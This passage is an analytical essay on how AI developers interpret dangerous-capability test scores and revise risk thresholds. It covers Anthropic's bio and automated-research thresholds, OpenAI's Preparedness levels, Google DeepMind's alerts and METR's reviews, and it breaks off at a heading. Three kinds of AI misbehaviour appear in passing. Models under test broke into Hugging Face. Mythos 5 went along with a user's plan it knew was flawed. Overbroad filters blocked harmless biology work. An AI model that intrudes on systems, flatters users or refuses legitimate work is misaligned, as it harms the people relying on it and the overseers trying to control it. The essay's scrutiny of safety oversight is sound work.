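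In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company thought that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold they stood for.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), too, a low score can settle whether a model has reached a threshold, but a high score may only lead to further testing. For each automated test, OpenAI sets a score in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the threshold. If the model stays below those scores, an internal Safety Advisory Group can conclude that it hasn't. If the model exceeds them, the group can accept that it has, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a lab study or testing by outside experts. Even low scores need some care, since OpenAI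 regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may eventually get a model to do.

### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic was in this position when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company's policy required stronger safeguards if a model had reached the threshold, or if the company hadn't yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

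Anthropic had been able to rule out that its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had crossed the threshold. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the biology tests, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it turned on the safeguards but left open the possibility of removing them if further tests were reassuring. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, had improved less and didn't come close enough to the threshold to need the safeguards.

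The test results weren't the only reason for the decision. After releasing 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had decided to give its next top model the stronger protections even if it hadn't shown they were necessary, partly to practice running them. The timing is therefore weaker evidence about Opus 4 than it looks.

Anthropic's main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of content about biological weapons. The company also offered rewards for finding ways around the classifiers and tightened security against theft of the model. It didn't try to block single facts that anyone can look up. The experts it consulted had advised that the danger lies mostly in help with long processes over many exchanges.

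These safeguards don't confirm that Opus 4 had the dangerous ability. If a company adds safeguards whenever it thinks the chance of a dangerous ability is above 5%, adding them shows only that it thinks the chance is above 5%. The safeguards are more relevant to the other half of the epidemic estimate, the risk if the ability exists, because they make the ability harder for an attacker to use.

### The zone of ambiguity

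Further testing didn't resolve the doubt. When Anthropic announced a rewritten policy in February 2026, it described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to argue strongly that the risk was high either. A long lab trial the company had supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished.

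Anthropic could still apply the safeguards despite the ambiguity, but its plans for influencing governments and competitors suffered more. The company had hoped to show them clear evidence of danger when a model reached a threshold, and to press for rules that applied to everyone. Being unable to rule out a danger is enough reason for a company to filter its own model, but it is a weak argument for a law. A forecast meant to trigger collective action once a model reaches a score is likely to have the same problem.

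Partly for this reason, Anthropic divided its policy into two parts. One covers what it plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the other covers what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known chemical and biological weapons, it plans to keep or improve its existing protections. The first version was stricter and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, replies that Anthropic had always been free to revise its commitments, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar ones.

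By June 2026, high scores hardly affected the decision about known weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports a VCT score of 56%, far above the expert average, but the company treated the score as only one indicator among several. It would have applied the safeguards by default, because the model was generally strong and the company hadn't been able to rule out that earlier, weaker models had reached the threshold.

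A low score didn't affect the decision either. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the 0.80 that Anthropic counts as notable, although two earlier Anthropic models had scored above that threshold. Anthropic attributed the low score to shorter answers that skipped small steps the marking scheme rewards, rather than to lower capability. This explanation is probably right, but if neither a high score nor a low one would change the decision, the test no longer serves the purpose the company adopted it for.

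### A harder threshold for new weapons

The difficult judgment was now whether a model had crossed the next threshold, which concerns new weapons at least comparable in consequence to COVID-19. A model crosses it if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop such a weapon.

Anthropic used harder tests. In one, models studied measurements of RNA sequences, predicted the properties of other sequences and designed new ones. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field. Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of these people on prediction, and one of its eight attempts at design beat the best of them.

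The strongest evidence came from an exercise with six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the teams without such a specialist outperformed all three that had one. Expert graders thought such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

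This result suggests that the model can make up for missing expertise, at least in writing plans. But six teams is a very small sample, and because every team had AI, the exercise can't show whether the specialists would have won without it. Nobody tested the plans in a lab or a field.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed the threshold, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. Reviewers rarely found the model's ideas new, and it tended to go along with a user's plan even after identifying a flaw in it. Anthropic gave less weight to the high scores because, in its experience, AI does worse in real work than on well-defined tests, an effect it knows best from software engineering.

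Anthropic still added safeguards when it released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, including new classifiers that pass requests about advanced biology to a less capable model. Only vetted users could get Mythos 5 without those limits. The company acted much as it had in 2025, although this time it said the model was below the threshold.

The wording of the threshold also affected the verdict. Anthropic had revised it on 26 May 2026, two weeks before releasing Mythos 5, to match more closely the danger it had in mind. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording covers only a model's ability to replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways it could help. A March 2025 version had covered models that could substantially increase what a moderately resourced state programme could develop. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift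 well-resourced threat actors", which sounds at least close to the older threshold.

The change seems reasonable. Nearly any good research assistant speeds up experts, so a threshold based on speed might apply to ordinary scientific software. But readers who see "not crossed" in two successive reports should check that both refer to the same threshold.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion in September 2026 for Claude Mythos 5.1, which had improved modestly, and kept the extra safeguards. The human evidence was thin, with three chemistry experts trying the model. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third scored its help at zero. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, agrees that the model probably hadn't crossed the threshold but criticises the reliance on what may have been fewer than ten experts.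 It also estimates that the people who took the RNA test had two to ten times the resources given to the model, so the model's score may understate its ability.

The arrangement was still in place at the end of the year. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. The public version has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and the other is for organisations that apply for access.

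Anthropic's cyber safeguards don't depend on declaring that a model has reached a threshold of this kind. The company's August 2026 risk report still leaves hacking out of its core threats, which Mowshowitz finds odd, but Anthropic restricts the ability anyway. When Fable 5's classifiers detect hacking, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, so the public version of Fable 5 is about as good at hacking as that older model.

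### OpenAI's High level

OpenAI has two levels for each danger it tracks. A model is High in biology if it gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help once connected to the right equipment.

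The baseline for the High threshold is the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were common. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons similarly uses the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline stops the standard from rising as people get used to AI. If each model were compared with the one before it, many small improvements could add up to a large danger without any single model crossing the threshold.

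In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* predicted that upcoming models would reach High, the level at which a model gives novices enough help to create a known threat, but placed o3 below it. By April, o3 had matched the best team of virologists, which was the condition for the 1.5% estimate. A model could therefore meet that condition and still, in its developer's judgment, fall short of High. The lab trial later gave OpenAI's view some support.

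OpenAI acknowledged that its classifications rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, and that they couldn't definitively predict misuse. Those assumptions could understate or overstate the risk. A step that OpenAI believes is very hard might be easy with good advice, or a step that the tests leave out might stop nearly everyone. The company argued that waiting for an attack before deciding on safeguards would be unacceptable, and it had already added early versions of them to o3.

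A month later, OpenAI treated a model as High in biology for the first time. The model was ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with the product, presented the classification as a precaution, since the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI classified the GPT-5.6 models the same way in 2026, by which time this had become its normal practice.

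OpenAI's safeguards also mean that a VCT score may not reflect the help the public can get from a model. The company trains its models to explain sensitive biology in general terms but to withhold detailed instructions and lab troubleshooting, the kind of help the VCT measures.

OpenAI considers a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first that OpenAI treated as High in this category. The company again called this a precaution, because it lacked definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish.

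In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The break-in is better evidence than a solved puzzle because it is much closer to the definition of High, and it makes the February precaution look well judged.

Precaution is much harder to apply at the Critical level, which for hacking includes the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI's framework requires the company to stop developing such a model until it has specified suitable safeguards. Treating a doubtful model as High means adding filters and security and annoying some customers, while treating it as Critical could mean losing the model. A company whose model has a 28% chance of having crossed the threshold might readily treat it as High but look hard for reasons not to treat it as Critical.

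Safeguards can also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability and weaker protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI could therefore reduce a model's safeguards even if the model's score and abilities hadn't changed.

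### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protections. The company's early-warning tests have lower thresholds, designed to trigger an alert before a model reaches a critical level. An alert calls for closer study and preparation, but doesn't mean the model has reached that level.

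In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for hacking, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the one for biological and similar weapons. Google didn't declare that either model had reached the critical level. Its February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports that this model also reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level.

This vocabulary would have helped the epidemic forecasters, because experts could have given one probability for a model that sets off the alert and another for a model that reaches the critical level. A VCT score that matches the top virologists' is more like an alert, but some of the experts may have answered as if it were the critical level.

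An alert becomes less useful once every new model sets it off, because it no longer distinguishes one model from another. The decision then depends on the follow-up tests, so outsiders need to see them. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complains that Google gave only a brief overview of its safety tests for Gemini 3 Pro and withheld many of the results. Anthropic published far more about Opus 4.5, though Mowshowitz found that it also withheld several results.

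### How each response changes the link between score and risk

The companies responded to high scores in four ways, often combining them for a single model. Each response has different implications for a risk estimate already tied to the score.

| Response | Example | What it implies about the score | What to do with an existing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as if the model has crossed the threshold | Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent | It no longer shows that the model is safe, but doesn't show that it is dangerous | Don't raise it because of the safeguards; consider lowering the risk from the protected model |
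| Add harder tests | RNA design, the crop exercise | The old test can't separate models with the ability from those without it | Use the new results to revise the chance of the ability |
| Rely on overall judgment | Claude Mythos 5 and known weapons | It is one piece of evidence among many | Look for the reasons behind the judgment and check which are new |
| Declare the level not reached | o3 in biology, Claude Mythos 5 and new weapons | A high score is compatible with lacking the ability | Lower it if the reasons concern the ability, but not if they concern the wording of the threshold |

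Forecasters may have no risk estimate tied to a harder test. Nobody asked the epidemic experts, for example, what the risk would be if a model beat most specialists at designing RNA, so an analyst has to judge how much a good result on that test changes the chance that the model has the ability. The new tests may also concern a different danger. Most of Anthropic's recent ones are about experts developing new weapons, while the worked example is about a person with ordinary training making a known kind of virus.

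According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model was the first Anthropic assessed under its rewritten policy, with less emphasis on whether a model had crossed a threshold and more on the overall level of risk. An overall judgment can take account of things that a score leaves out, such as whether a model notices its own mistakes, but it is harder for others to repeat. Two careful groups could look at the same evidence and disagree, much as the two groups of hacking experts did.

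Saying that a model is below the level can be the most informative response, but only if the company gives its reasons, because a bare "not reached" leaves an analyst nothing to check. If the company says "the model executes plans that it knows are flawed," it is making a claim about the model's ability, and an analyst can check whether later models still do this.

### Companies judging their own results

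In all these cases the company set the threshold, chose most of the tests and made the final decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own leaders, senior management can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process. This may not matter much when results are clear, but a company that wants to release a model can read ambiguous results favourably, perhaps without noticing.

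Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agrees with the decision to release that model under the 2025 safeguards but argues that Anthropic's process was breaking down and couldn't be relied on to give the right answer for a stronger model. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 also accepts Anthropic's conclusion, but finds it highly concerning that the company asked no third party to assess the model's chemical and biological abilities before release. Anthropic had given outsiders a version of the model to examine for other risks.

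Companies can also change what they have promised to measure. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that the company hadn't publicly done this when it released Opus 4 with third-level protections, yet said it had ruled out the need for the fourth. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic did have a written threshold for more dangerous biological abilities, so its claim to have ruled out the fourth level wasn't meaningless, but outsiders couldn't see what a model would have had to do to cross that threshold.

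When a company adds safeguards as a precaution, outsiders can end up with less evidence about what its model can do. Anthropic writes in its system card for Mythos 5 that it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed the threshold when the right safeguards are already in place. This is a sensible use of the company's time, but analysts trying to work out whether the model has the ability need that detail, and they may get less of it as safeguards become routine.

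The companies' best reply is that they applied precautions before they had proof. Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted models that nobody had shown to be above the threshold. A company that only wanted to avoid trouble would have described its model as below the threshold.

The precautions also blocked legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because it had been stopping too much harmless work. Fable 5 continued to block virology and toxicology requests. The cut shows that the first filters were too broad, not that the model had become less dangerous. Anthropic had half expected the filters to be too broad when it chose wide coverage so that it could launch sooner.

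This reply is convincing for the lower thresholds, where the companies acted against their commercial interest, but less so for the higher ones, where admitting that a model had crossed would be far more expensive and the companies have so far concluded that none has. Anthropic's extra safeguards on Mythos 5 support the reply, but they cost much less than the protection against well-resourced states that it recommends for the industry at that level. Anthropic acknowledged that such a state could have a significant chance of getting at the unprotected model if it made a determined attempt.

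Safeguards also work only where a company applies them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and the lack of filters doesn't show that anyone misused the model. But an analyst who lowers a risk estimate because a company treats its model as dangerous should allow for the chance that some people can use it without the safeguards.

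## Judging a threshold that was changed before it was met

Anthropic introduced a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024, changed its wording four times, and announced in November 2026 that it had met the latest version. The threshold reflects a worry that AI that speeds up AI research could bring all the other dangers sooner than people can prepare. Anyone who estimated the risk once Anthropic's models crossed this threshold now has to work out whether the company met the version they had in mind.

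### From a researcher's tasks to the pace of progress

Under the October 2024 policy, a model would reach the threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, judged by its performance on representative tasks, or if it caused a "dramatic acceleration" in effective compute. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic estimated that it had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, the product of a 4.2-fold increase from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training. Two years of growth at that rate in a single year would be a 35 × 35 increase, which the company rounded to 1,000-fold.

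The policy also had a quick way to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. If the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic would assume it couldn't automate research either. This check works only while models fail such tasks. By 2026, the lowest of METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was over 11 hours.

In March 2025, Anthropic turned the two parts into separate thresholds. It kept the definition of acceleration but dropped the mention of representative tasks from the definition of the researcher threshold. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher would need security against non-state thieves, plus a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Dramatic acceleration would require at least enough security to stop states from stealing the model.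 In 2024 Anthropic had expected to need that stronger security in both cases, so the split had already lowered the security requirement for the easier threshold.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the researcher threshold. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic published a rewritten policy without the researcher threshold. The remaining threshold was a model that could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

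By then most of the evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the models. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also objected that the report overlooked the chance of a large speed-up before AI fully automated research.

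Outside tests were reaching their limits too. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it also based that judgment on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's own best task-based tests had saturated by August.

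| Version | What would meet the threshold | Security against theft by states |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model does all the work of an entry-level researcher, or a year brings two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace | Expected, especially for acceleration |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds | Required for acceleration only |
| February 2026 | A model could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one | Recommended for the whole industry |
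| April 2026 | Models could replace all research staff, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI | Recommended for the whole industry |
| July 2026 | Models could replace all research staff, or progress is also twice as fast as the best past pace without AI | Recommended for the whole industry |

### What the July 2026 definition requires

Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as up to five times what those people cost. If they cost $500 million a year, models that could do all their work for $2.5 billion a year would count. This is much harder than replacing one entry-level researcher, and the company's research would probably speed up greatly well before its models could do it.

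Anthropic also reaches the threshold if there is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which has three parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
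- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The policy gives an example of doubled progress. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold. Two normal years would bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled if that gain takes only one year.

To achieve this, AI has to do much more than double researchers' output. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three years of normal improvement. Cotra (2026) adds, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so tripling the pace of their discoveries takes more than three times the work. In a simple model where work and experiments matter equally, it takes three squared, or nine, times the work. Cotra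 allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate, but METR had criticised the company's earlier survey for relying on this kind of self-report.

The April 2026 revision mattered because this multiplier is large. Readers had pointed out that the February wording could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. Cotra estimates that doubling researchers' productivity at a company would take only a fifth as much help from AI as doubling the rate of progress.

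The July revision addressed a different case, in which AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose a shortage of computing power would slow progress to 4-fold a year without AI, and AI raises it to 16-fold. That counts as double the rate, because progress at 4-fold a year takes two years to reach 16-fold, and it could be enough under the April version. The July version requires double the fastest past rate, so if that was 9-fold a year, progress would have to reach 81-fold. Anthropic explained that when AI only offsets a slowdown, progress may well continue at a steady pace. It wanted the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and acknowledged that this had been difficult to define.

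### How Anthropic came to meet it

In its August risk report, which covered models up to 15 July 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR had read. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used the report's private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

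METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR published that review on 5 November alongside a broader assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

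The main public evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. It shows progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than competitors do, or because its earlier scores were too low. The July definition refers to progress in AI capabilities without specifying whose models count, so whether the pace of progress has doubled could depend on that choice alone.

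METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The policy requires only that AI could plausibly account for much of a doubling, so the uncertain part is whether the pace has doubled.

Some of the speed-up on the index could also come from narrow training for its benchmarks. Anthropic stopped relying on individual task tests because they had become too easy for the models, but the best public measure of overall progress still depends on tests of well-specified tasks. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

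Readers can't check much of the rest. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. It also warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

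In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, had already concluded from it that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The policy requires the same of Anthropic whether a doubling has been observed or is only expected, but the difference matters for a risk estimate. If the doubling has already happened, faster progress has had a year to add to the risk, whereas an expected doubling might not happen. The public evidence is compatible with both views, since the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

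### Did the company already know the result?

A company that learns more about a danger should improve its definitions, so changing a threshold isn't suspicious in itself. The change is easier to trust if the company made it before knowing whether its models would reach the threshold.

The March 2025 split does well here, since Anthropic could still rule out almost a year later that a model had reached the lower of the two thresholds. The February 2026 rewrite does worse because Anthropic removed the researcher threshold two weeks after announcing that it was getting hard to show a model hadn't reached it.

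The timing of the July revision is also awkward. It took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the August report, in which Anthropic privately put the speed-up at just under two. The public record doesn't show when the company first calculated that figure, but it was monitoring for signs of acceleration and probably knew it was getting close. But the revision gained Anthropic little, since four months later it announced that it had met the stricter version.

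### Would it have made the change if the result had gone the other way?

Nobody can observe this directly, but the direction of past changes is some evidence. A company that corrects every fault it finds should sometimes make a threshold easier to reach. If it notices only the faults that would lead it to cross the threshold too early, its changes will nearly always make the threshold harder to reach.

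Most of these changes made the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic replaced the entry-level researcher in the threshold with the entire research staff, chose the more demanding meaning of "double" in April, and added a second baseline in July. The July version also requires that further acceleration "seems likely", while the April version required only that it "could" happen.

The April choice is still easy to defend because the 2024 policy had already defined acceleration as growth in effective compute, not in researchers' productivity. Anthropic was restoring that definition after a vague summary in February.

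Another change in April probably made the threshold easier to meet. Anthropic stopped comparing progress with the 2018–2024 average, which it had put at 35-fold a year, and began comparing it with the progress it would expect without AI. If that expected rate is close to the 9-fold in the policy's example, 81-fold progress in a year would meet the threshold, whereas the old rule required 1,000-fold. But the example isn't an estimate, and the second baseline in July may have cancelled some of the difference. The pattern somewhat supports the suspicion that Anthropic mostly looked for faults in one direction, but it isn't strong evidence.

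### Does new evidence support the change?

The move away from task tests is well supported, since METR couldn't find an upper limit with its hardest tasks and Anthropic's best tests had saturated. Every version of the threshold has also counted dramatic acceleration of research, and keeping that criterion fits METR's objection that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automated it.

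The case for dropping the entry-level researcher threshold is weaker. Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that a model could do an entry-level researcher's work. That difficulty is a reason to look for better evidence or to assume, as the March 2025 policy required, that a model has the ability, because an ability isn't less dangerous when it is hard to measure. The rewrite kept part of the protection, because a separate threshold now covers AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, and Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for its strongest models.

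The company justified the July change with an argument rather than a finding, after a question came up in discussion about what should happen if AI was only offsetting a slowdown in progress. The argument is reasonable because the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress. But if a shortage of computing power caused the slowdown, the shortage could end, and progress would then jump because AI was already doing so much of the research. The revised threshold might give little warning of that jump.

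### Did the safeguards change too?

Redefining a threshold does less harm if the protections it triggers stay in place. Outsiders have more reason to object if the company also weakens those protections.

Critics argue that Anthropic has loosened its commitments as its models approached them, and the changelogs contain several examples. The 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 Anthropic made this ability a prompt for further testing instead, explaining that the level it had first chosen didn't call for the stronger safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of protection, it changed that level's security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger from automated research was sabotage by the AI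 rather than theft.

The most serious change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic's policy required any model that reached the dramatic acceleration threshold to have at least enough security to keep states from stealing it, and the company had promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The new policy makes that level of security a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic's own plan is to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, and improve its attempts to break its own safeguards. The company warns that it alone can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

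Anthropic's reason is that the risk depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it hasn't matched them.

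This is a serious argument, but it would have applied just as well in 2023, when there were already several competitors. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and others overtake it, had "not yet arisen". So the company dropped a demanding promise because of a prediction, at about the time the promise might have started to constrain it. Its defenders can point out that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy and published each change. That answers a charge of secrecy, but critics can still object that a commitment provides little assurance if a company drops it when it becomes hard to keep.

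It isn't clear that the old promise would have applied in November. The 2025 threshold required progress at double the 2018–2024 pace, while METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Nobody seems to have published a figure showing whether Anthropic had also met the old definition.

### Did anyone independent check?

Without METR's review, the public would have known only that the speed-up was below two, and not that Anthropic itself thought it might be higher. METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies, so it has an interest in seeing them work, but that interest seems as likely to make it strict as lenient.

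The redactions make METR's check less reassuring to outsiders, who can't repeat the analysis and can only decide whether to accept METR's judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from the assessment that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. The absence of such a bottleneck would matter a great deal for any risk estimate, but the claim is hard to evaluate without the redacted evidence.

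METR also examined whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, not whether the company should have changed it. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes that it hadn't requested one for the August report and thinks it should next time.

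Until November, the policy required Anthropic to arrange an external review only if it concluded that a model had crossed the automated research threshold and the public report was so heavily redacted that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Whether anyone else had to check the company's work therefore depended on its own judgment about the threshold. Now that Anthropic has announced that it met the threshold, a heavily redacted report on such a model would need a full outside review. Its next risk report is due by mid-February 2027.

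## Writing estimates that last past the score

Anthropic could rewrite its threshold as it learned more, but forecasters can't change a condition after experts have answered. The wording therefore has to allow for a model that meets the condition early, meets it by an unexpected route, or has different safeguards than expected. Some conditions do this much better than others, but they usually have greater drawbacks.

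### A single score

The 1.5% epidemic estimate depends on a single test score, which is quick to obtain but hard to interpret later.

A benchmark also costs less than a laboratory trial, but the difference is smaller per year of useful life. Righetti points out in a post for METR that much of a biology benchmark's value came from showing that models couldn't yet match experts, and that models now beat most such tests within months. The VCT could never show this for the leading models, which had outscored the median virologist before SecureBio published it.

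### A measured effect on people

Parry and colleagues tied their forecasts to the result of a future trial. They asked people to imagine a 2026 repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models but the same design, tasks and number of participants. If 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it, the median forecast of a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.7%. It was 1.3% if half of participants succeeded and 0.3% if only 5% did.

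These answers form a rough curve, with each extra percentage point of success adding about 0.02 percentage points of risk. If the real result were 15%, an analyst could use the curve to estimate a risk of about 0.5%, although nobody was asked about that case. How a model was trained also matters much less than with a test score, because leaked VCT answers won't help a novice grow cells.

A trial result is still imprecise. If 19 of 77 people succeeded (25%), the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 16% to 35%. On the curve, that interval corresponds to a risk between 0.5% and 0.9%, which is a small range compared with how much experts disagree.

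There is also weak evidence that forecasts tied to what people can do are more stable than forecasts tied to scores. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave a median estimate of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, very close to the later group's 1.3%. The two groups' estimates tied to the score were much further apart. The agreement could be a coincidence, since making influenza is harder than the trial's tasks and the two surveys defined the harm slightly differently.

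The main drawback of a trial is that it takes far longer than the days or few weeks companies often have between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti suggests that a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models come out, could help if decision-makers needed constant evidence. Each model would then have fewer participants, so the trial would mostly detect large effects.

The respondents didn't expect a large effect soon. After they learned the 2025 result, their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Forecasters have often underestimated progress on benchmarks, so these forecasts may also be too low.

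### The ability itself

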